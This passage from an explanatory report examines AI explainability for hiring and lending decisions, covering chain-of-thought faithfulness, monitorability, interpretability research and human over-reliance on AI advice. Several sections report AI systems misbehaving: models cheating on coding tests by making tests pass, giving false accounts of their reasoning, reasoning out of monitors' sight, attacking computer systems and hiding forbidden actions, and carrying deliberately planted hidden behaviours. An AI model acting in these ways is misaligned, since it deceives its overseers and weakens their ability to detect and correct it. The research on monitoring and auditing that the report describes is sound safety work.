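DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the gap comes from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement. A companion paper by Young, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), classified the same 10,276 answers in three ways and got rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent.

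The methods disagreed most about the professor hint. One began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement, which gave a rate of 97.3 per cent. The method behind the 53.9 per cent in the table used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text can mention the professor but attribute the answer to something else. Similarly, an explanation that mentions Marta's career break may not disclose that the break was the reason she was not given an interview.

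Marta would also normally see only the model's answer, not its reasoning. Young found words connected with the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Answers are usually shorter than the reasoning, so any given word is less likely to appear in them, but a rejected applicant still doesn't get the information.

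Even the bank may be unable to get the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses, for safety, to give customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. Google's Vertex AI shows the reasoning in its own console but withholds it from software that calls the model.

All these experiments used an obvious clue added to the prompt. The real influences on Marta's rank may be subtler, and nobody knows them in advance, so these percentages don't measure the chance that her explanation is true. The experiments do show that a plausible chain of thought can omit the cause of an answer. A bank would have to test its own model to find out how often this happens.

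### Explanations for different groups of people

Employees at the bank might themselves choose whom to reject and use the language model only to write the letters. Veldanda tested whether models treat people equally when explaining decisions like these. The study used 80 scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal judgments. Each came in two versions that differed only in a detail, such as a name, that signalled the person's sex, race, age or religion. The prompt specified the decision, and five models explained it. Veldanda compared the length, tone, certainty and complexity of the two explanations in each of the 400 resulting pairs.

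The study reports significant differences on all eight measures, but this result is weaker than it sounds because Veldanda measured the size of each difference regardless of its direction. These sizes cannot be negative, so almost any variation in wording produces a positive average. Half the pairs differed by at least 13.5 words, but the study does not report how much two letters would differ if both names suggested, for example, a Christian man.

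The test of direction is more informative. Four of the 25 comparisons were significant, while chance alone would produce about one. Women received explanations about 17 words longer than men's, with more separate reasons. Muslims received about one and a half fewer reasons than Christians, but that figure is based on only eight scenarios. The results are a better reason for further testing than for claiming that language models generally explain decisions worse to minorities.

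Extreme cases are a problem whichever group they affect. Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. Telling the models to ignore personal characteristics did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone. A bank could avoid most of these differences by using a fixed template for its letters.

### Reasoning as a warning sign

A chain of thought can be useful without being a complete account. OpenAI uses it to detect misconduct, such as cheating on a coding task by making the tests pass without fixing the program. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the company measures "monitorability" instead of faithfulness because they consider faithfulness very hard or impossible to measure. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict some property of a model's behaviour, for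 example from its reasoning. If a model multiplies two long numbers and skips the step "2 × 2 = 4", its reasoning is incomplete, but an observer can still follow it.

Their score is roughly the share of bad cases the observer catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. An observer that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work would score 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Google DeepMind, 2025) instead checks whether a person can read the text and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

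OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that in almost every setting, observers who saw a model's reasoning did much better than those who saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Larger models tended to be harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability, since they can do more of the work internally. A developer could therefore use a smaller model and let it reason for longer, but this would take more computing and slightly lower capability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". The size of the tax is uncertain because the company trained each model in that comparison only once.

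OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, did not noticeably harm monitorability in two large training runs. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which rewarding correct answers alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy. Both findings can be true because monitorability and faithfulness are different properties.

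The newest models' written reasoning seems to reveal less about how they reach their answers than that of the models OpenAI tested in 2025. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, less of what drives an answer will appear in the written reasoning, even if companies disclose that reasoning honestly.

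### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers can also look inside the network. As a model reads Marta's CV, each of its units, or neurons, produces a number called an activation. Early studies found that single neurons often responded to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that a network stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and that each neuron takes part in many patterns.

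A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns, which researchers call features. Suppose three neurons have activations of 3, 1 and 2. The autoencoder might have learned one feature with the pattern (1, 0, 1), which appears in text about Paris, and another with the pattern (1, 1, 0), which appears in text about screwdrivers. Then:

> (3, 1, 2) = 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1, 0)

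The text is strongly about Paris and weakly about screwdrivers, although the first neuron alone could not have revealed that. A real autoencoder learns thousands or millions of features by minimising a sum like this one:

> error in rebuilding the activations + λ × total strength of the active features

The second term pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time, and λ sets the trade-off, as in Rudin's rule lists.

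An attribution graph traces how features affect one another as a model produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it had used the Texas features to reach its original answer.

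The same research found that the model gave a false account of how it added numbers. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

The researchers got a satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs covered only a small part of what the model did. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. Marta's CV may have 800 words, and the model compared it with 599 others.

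An attribution graph describes a substitute network that imitates the original, so Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations also applies to it. Experiments like the one with Texas and California reduce this worry, but researchers have to repeat them for each claim.

### The return to single neurons

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lost confidence in sparse autoencoders in 2025. It had tried to use their features to recognise prompts with harmful intent, but a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations did better, especially on types of prompt that had not appeared in training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and other members of the team, describes a wider move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards methods that solve specific problems.

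Other researchers went back to individual neurons and found them easier to interpret than expected. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that tracing a computation through neurons needs no more parts than tracing it through a sparse autoencoder's features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related functions. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, using weaker tools and an older model.

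Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Cammarata would call that one job with an offshoot, but someone stricter might not. Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, also sells interpretability tools.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. One neuron responded to two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promoted the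 same name, "John", for both.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how much such descriptions can explain. In one model they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in its specialised neurons, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate it. But the test compared passages that activate a neuron with randomly chosen ones, and a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah.

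These studies weaken one of Rudin's objections, because they examine the original model instead of an imitation. They still do not make Marta's ranking readable, just as a random forest is not readable even when each of its trees is. The number of neurons that matter also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons 23 models need for each fragment of text to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. For long outputs, Suzuki and Wang's theorem rules out an explanation that is both short and complete, whatever units the explanation uses.

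Most of this research uses models with public weights. In another pseudonymous post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows how far the findings apply to those companies' closed models, but expects at least some findings to carry over.

### How developers use these methods

Developers mostly look inside models to find particular faults. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that the team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, but over the past year has shifted to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators need to know what was represented inside the model when it acted.

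One tool for explaining large language models is the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation, whether or not they appear in its output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Developers publish some results in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and tests. The finding about unwritten reasoning appears in the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has added monitorability results to several older cards. It has also promised to include them in the cards for its future frontier reasoning models, for as long as the method remains important to its safety strategy. A regulator can compare these figures from one model to the next, but they do not explain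 individual decisions.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who only wants to block harmful text may therefore do better with a classifier, even though it explains less.

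### Language models designed to be readable

Developers could also train language models to be simpler inside. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to many others. In November 2025 OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, about small models in which almost all the connection weights are zero. This lets researchers isolate the few connections that a task needs.

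One task was to close a piece of text in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found one unit that detected quotation marks and another that distinguished single marks from double ones. A later part of the network copied the right type to the end. For simple tasks like this, the circuits needed were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

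OpenAI's researchers estimated that training and running these readable models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of equal ability. If the bank spent €1,000 on computing for its hiring tool, a readable version might cost between €100,000 and €1 million, if anyone could build one that good. Even then, understanding the model's parts would not guarantee that people could understand how it ranked applicants. A law that required readable models for text would currently amount to a ban on capable language models.

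### Two forecasts

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei gave the best-known case for optimism. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would reliably diagnose problems such as deception or a desire for power, and bet strongly that researchers would achieve this within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He feared that very powerful AI would arrive before researchers reached that goal, and wanted companies and governments to speed up the research. He also noted that opaque models cannot legally be used for some work, such as mortgage assessments.

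The findings about neurons support his view that progress can be quick. Cammarata, who helped popularise the idea that networks tangle unrelated concepts together, now thinks the outlook may be far better than that idea implied. AI agents can also run experiments on millions of neurons, which no team of people could do by hand.

Sceptics can point out that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have changed strategy, and that neither team's plans now depend on fully understanding a model. This does not prove that full understanding is impossible, since both teams also wanted results sooner. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) say in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that current methods are far from providing a full understanding of agents that work through long tasks, but that narrower work on safety-critical mechanisms is tractable. Models are also changing quickly, and a method that works on this year's designs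 may not work on the next.

Much of this disagreement is about diagnosing faults in models. A scan that reliably detected deception would be very valuable to a regulator, but it would not explain why Marta came 21st. She needs to know how a model that may have nothing wrong with it made one comparison between ordinary candidates. Even if Amodei wins his bet, that kind of explanation could take longer.

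### Records of what the system did

Syed and colleagues argue that companies which use AI agents will more probably satisfy the law by reconstructing what happened than by presenting a chain of thought. Methods such as SHAP and LIME explain a single prediction, whereas an agent may search the web, consult a database and act on the results over many steps. A useful record would contain the agent's inputs, its use of other software, any human approvals and the outcome. For Marta's application, it might look like this:

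| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | A recruiter asks for the best 20 candidates and gives priority to experience of managing people |
| 09:01 | The system converts 600 CVs to plain text; the second page of Marta's fails to load |
| 09:04 | The model ranks the CVs and puts Marta 21st |
| 09:30 | The recruiter approves the first 20 without opening any other CV |

Marta's second page describes six years as a team leader. The record shows the mistake, and people can correct it without understanding the model. The model's stated reason, that she had limited experience managing people, would have alerted her that something was wrong but not what.

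The bank can also run the ranking again on the stored inputs. One more run proves little, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose Marta reaches the top 20 in 40 of 100 runs with only the first page of her CV, and in 90 of 100 runs with both pages. The missing page clearly mattered. The 40 successes also show that, even with the faulty CV, her place just below the cutoff was largely due to chance.

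The log of a single ranking, like a refusal letter, seldom reveals discrimination. The supplier of a rented model may withdraw the version that ranked Marta, and then nobody can repeat the run. Syed and colleagues report that developers have not agreed on a standard format for agents' logs. The logs also hold personal data about all 600 applicants, which the bank has to protect and eventually delete.

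### What a law could truthfully require

A legislature could already require the bank to keep such records and give Marta the part that concerns her. It could also require the bank to state the criteria it set and, if she challenges the result, to repeat the ranking with corrected information. A court might accept a good record and an employee's own reasons as the explanation that Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires.

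If the bank must instead give the model's real reasons, it can easily produce a text but cannot vouch for its accuracy. Even the best model in Young's tests failed to acknowledge the hint in about one case in ten. A legislature could let the bank send such a text if the bank labels it as unverified, or if an employee reads the CV and adopts the reasons as her own. In the second case, the bank would be answerable for the employee's reasons, much as Górski recommends for credit.

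If no employee takes part, the GDPR may require more, because of the words "actually applied" in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The bank can describe the steps around the model, but nobody can yet give a verified account of how a large language model compared 600 CVs. On a strict reading of the ruling, the bank could not lawfully leave that ranking to the model alone.

The law could require more of developers, who have the weights. They could report how monitorable each new model is, disclose which internal checks they ran and what they found, and keep the raw reasoning from serious incidents for investigators. Outside assessors could repeat some of the checks. But no developer could honestly certify that it fully understands a frontier model.

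Lawmakers would also do harm if they made the chain of thought the official explanation for customers. A developer whose model wrote "this applicant seems too old" would have a reason to train it to write something more acceptable, and the training might change the text without changing how the model ranks applicants. OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong training pressure on its models' reasoning, because doing so could make the text less useful for detecting misconduct.

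## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Even if Dana's bank gives its loan officers a model they can read and sends applicants only statements the bank has checked, the officers might follow the model when it is wrong, and Dana might be unable to act on her letter. Many experiments have tested how people use explanations of AI advice, and the results are mostly disappointing.

### Readable models and unusual cases

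*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat.

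In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the opaque eight-fact version, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and typical US prices.

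The researchers suspect information overload. When they added a note pointing out the odd layout, the gap between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula were also better at correcting its errors in an experiment where they had estimated every price themselves before seeing the model.

These results are compatible with the pneumonia example, in which researchers who knew some medicine had time to study their model. A loan officer with 40 applications to process is in a position more like the participants'. Still, the participants were laypeople recruited online, and the finding about errors is based mostly on one unusual flat.

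### Explanations that make wrong advice more persuasive

Researchers call it over-reliance when someone accepts an AI system's incorrect output or wrongly leaves a decision to it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI was much better at the task than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have looked like an improvement. In one of these studies, people correctly classified 51 per cent of hotel reviews as genuine or fake on their own and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone classified 87 per cent correctly.

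Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were favourable, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and the AI scored 84. People who saw the AI's advice and its level of confidence scored 89, and those who also saw which words had influenced the AI scored 88. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

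An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out. A bank has a loan officer review a model's advice on 100 applications to catch its mistakes, and the advice is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, she follows 68 of the right recommendations and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she decides 80 cases correctly. With explanations, she follows 72 of the right recommendations and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, so she still decides 80 cases correctly but catches a third fewer of the model's mistakes.

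For book reviews, however, explanations made people somewhat better at rejecting the AI's wrong advice, perhaps because most people found its mistakes easy to spot. The content of an explanation matters too. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the experiments on reviews and found that the explanations contained little useful information that people lacked. In another study, on detecting deceptive text, the explanations improved people's decisions.

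### Doctors and factory experts

Bad advice can mislead professionals too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and X-rays. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0 per cent. They then received advice from an ordinary model in three cases and from a systematically biased one in three others. About half also saw image-based explanations of the advice.

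| Source of the advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. The data are compatible with effects from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible. Some explanations highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

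The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI advice raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

Explanations worked much better in a manufacturing experiment. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found that experts who saw heatmaps with the AI's predictions had a median error rate one fifth that of experts who saw predictions without heatmaps. One possible reason is that an expert can check a heatmap by looking at the highlighted spot, whereas a loan officer can't tell whether Dana will repay by looking at her debts.

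### Advice from language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The first two columns of figures show how often people answered correctly. The last two use these results to estimate how accurate people would be overall with a model that is right half the time and with one that is right nine times in ten, assuming they would treat both models alike.

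| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall, model right 50% of the time | Overall, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations make people more likely to agree with a model, so they are more valuable when the model is accurate. Sources protected people from wrong answers better than explanations did, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself (69.7 per cent, against 83.3 per cent for a consistent one). A developer could therefore increase over-reliance by making its model's explanations more coherent without making its answers more accurate.

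In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a pupil would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain amount. Written explanations from GPT-4o made people follow its predictions more often but did not significantly change their accuracy. Further analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

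The best evidence for language-model explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who received GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists who received a list of five possible diagnoses did less well. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they still adopted it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 per cent when radiologists received a wrong diagnosis without the list or the reasoning.

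Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained after statistical adjustment for this difference. It was not significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, but that comparison excluded many of the cases where advice mattered most.

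According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), how well AI support works depends on the task, so different decisions may need different kinds of support. A regulator therefore cannot assume that an explanation format that works for radiologists will also work for loan officers.

### Combining the experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference.

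People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with. In one study, people correctly identified 81 per cent of birds in photographs, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. At detecting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was better, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

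Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and were more hopeful. When people got explanations and learned the correct answer after each case, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. When people got explanations but no feedback, the combination fell short by 0.31.

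None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them may be responsible. Experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues gave immediate feedback but found no gain in accuracy from explanations. Lending is also a hard field to learn in, because an officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether someone she refused would have repaid.

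### Laws that rely on human oversight

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires that users can interpret a high-risk system's output, and Article 14 requires human oversight that guards against over-reliance on it. For *From Regulation to Interaction* (2025), Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci interviewed eight experts about these rules. Several feared that companies would respond to their vague wording with superficial explanations.

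Even sincere oversight may fail to prevent discrimination. In an experiment with 1,411 participants, personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, and EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, so changing the model reduced some bias that the overseers did not.

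Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm. An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for the AI Act to require such tests. The article describes an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

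Dana's bank could cheaply test whether explanations help its officers catch bad advice. It could give them 200 past applications, plant wrong advice in 20, and count how many errors they catch with and without explanations. If they catch only four, a regulator should not accept their review as a safeguard. The bank could then try having officers form their own view before seeing the advice, or flagging unusual applications, since both seemed to help in the experiments on flats. Colorado's new law already takes a similar approach by requiring reviewers to look at the primary evidence.

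### What notices do for the people they concern

Dana, who does not supervise the model, needs grounds for a complaint or a way to get the loan next time. Some of the evidence on whether notices provide these comes from systems that may not have used AI.

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on 1,001 consumers who had checked their credit records with a researcher's help. About one in five had an error that a credit agency corrected after a dispute, and about one in twenty had errors that could have made their loans more expensive. People can evidently find mistakes in their own data with help, but these consumers saw their records rather than an explanation of a decision.

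Most people do not appeal a refusal. Private Medicare plans, which mainly insure older Americans, must give reasons and explain how to appeal when they refuse to approve treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly reversed about four fifths of those. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so most refusals may still have been correct, but some of the people who did not appeal would probably have won. It is also unclear how much the stated reasons helped, because there is no comparison group that received none.

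Advice can be true but impossible to follow. Suppose Dana's bank writes:

> We refused your loan because our model estimated an 11 per cent risk that you would default, and our limit is 8 per cent. If you had worked for your present employer for six years instead of one, and nothing else had been different, the estimate would have been 7.9 per cent and we would have made the loan.

Dana's only option is to wait five years, and by then the bank will probably have replaced the model. If she moves to a better-paid job, the five years start again.

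Advice to reduce her debt payments from 30 to 22 per cent of her income sounds more practical. If she earns €3,000 a month, she has to cut her payments from €900 to €660. Paying off a debt that costs €240 a month might take several thousand euros, and if she had that much she might not need the loan. She could instead spread the debt over more years, which would lower her payments and her estimated risk, but she would pay more interest and might not be a safer borrower.

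The bank could search only for changes that applicants can make within six months, offer Dana a choice of them, and promise to honour the offer for that long. If there are none, the bank should tell her in the letter, so that she at least does not waste money trying to improve her score.

A well-written letter may also discourage a justified complaint. Marusich and colleagues cite research in which people found a language model's narrative more convincing than the SHAP explanation behind it in 93 per cent of cases. Official guidance quoted by State and colleagues suggests that lenders tell applicants that credit scoring "helps them make fair and responsible lending decisions", which might reassure Dana but gives her nothing to contest.

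### What the public prefers

Members of the public have to accept the rules even if they never receive a notice. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) ran two UK citizens' juries, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors chose between more accurate AI systems and ones that were easier to explain. They preferred accuracy in the two medical scenarios and leaned towards explanation in hiring. In criminal justice, they valued the two about equally, which *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) also notes.

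Jurors who favoured accuracy pointed to the consequences of wrong decisions and more efficient services. Those who favoured explanation wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and humans to be able to find and correct bias. A rejected job applicant can use feedback in her next application, whereas a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly. The meaning of accuracy is also clearer for a stroke diagnosis than for hiring, where a model may be "accurate" only in the sense that it agrees with an employer's past choices.

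Nussberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,475 people across seven studies and found that they valued interpretability in many uses of AI, most of all when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when people had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first under those same conditions. This result is hard to reconcile with the juries' view of hiring, since a job is often both important and scarce. People may reach different conclusions after five days of discussion than they do when answering a survey.

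Thirty-six jurors are too few to settle national policy. Both studies also asked people to choose between accuracy and explanation, and Rudin would object that this choice is often unnecessary for tables of data, such as credit records. The results are stronger evidence against applying one explainability rule to every sector than they are in favor of any particular rule.

Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals, who treated accuracy and legal compliance as essential. Ease of understanding mattered mainly because it affected whether people trusted and used a tool. If banks choose explanations to encourage trust and use, they may favor ones that persuade staff over ones that help staff find errors.

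### Dignity and deterrence

Supporters of a duty to explain can accept most of these findings and still argue that the bank owes Dana reasons because she is a person with plans of her own, even if the reasons don't help her get a loan. Experiments on accuracy do not refute this argument. But the bank does not treat her with respect if it gives her a false explanation, and it barely does if it sends her the same standard paragraph as everyone else.

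Researchers could test whether explanations make people feel respected by giving a bank's refused applicants a real explanation, an empty one or none. But Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people often found explanations compelling even when they contained little. If applicants felt as respected after an empty explanation as after a real one, their feelings would be a poor measure of whether the bank had treated them properly.

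The deterrence argument is that a bank will take more care if it must give reasons, which would benefit even applicants who never read their letters. The bank might, for example, drop an input it would be embarrassed to mention. This is plausible, but the Medicare figures are not encouraging. Insurers had to give reasons and lost most appeals, yet they kept issuing refusals that they reversed when someone objected. Because so few people appeal, a careless refusal may cost an insurer little.

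Comparing companies' decisions before and after a duty to explain them takes effect would provide better evidence. Colorado's duty takes effect in January 2027, and it would be especially useful to study in hiring and housing, where applicants have fewer existing rights to reasons than in credit. Researchers could send employers and landlords pairs of applications that differ only in sex or origin, in Colorado and in similar states, and see whether unequal treatment declines. They could also check which inputs companies remove from their models and how often reviewers reverse decisions. If reversals become common but first decisions do not improve, the law will have helped people who complain without making companies more careful.

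## The case for accepting opaque models that are proven to work

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used these examples to argue that a hospital can reasonably rely on an AI model it cannot explain if careful tests show that the model works. By the same reasoning, Dana's bank should have to prove that its opaque model makes fewer mistakes than the points table, but should not have to explain how the model reached 11 per cent.

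### Testing before explanation

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge needs a certain beam because they know most of the relevant causes. Doctors know much less about how diseases and drugs work, and their theories are often wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there.

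Treatments based on plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons removed as much of the breast as possible because they thought this made cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were mistaken. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed cancer and died more often than the comparison group.

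London adds that doctors' judgement is also opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often cannot say exactly how she weighed them. A model is easier to check, because researchers can run it on thousands of cases and count its errors. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some benefit to patients makes up for the diagnoses those models miss.

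London also reads the pneumonia case differently from the researchers who rejected the neural network. The network correctly predicted that patients with asthma seldom died under the care hospitals then gave them, and was wrong only as a guide to who could do without that care. London proposes approving a model for a narrow task, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and testing it on that task in several places and against current practice. But the researchers discovered the problem by reading a rule, whereas a trial in which the model decided whom to admit would have exposed it only after some patients had come to harm.

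In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to create justified trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorously validating models, both on data like the developer's own and on data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi does want one kind of transparency, because she thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong.

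Accurate predictions do not guarantee better care, since doctors may ignore them or learn nothing new from them. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* therefore also calls for impact studies, which measure whether a model improves the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

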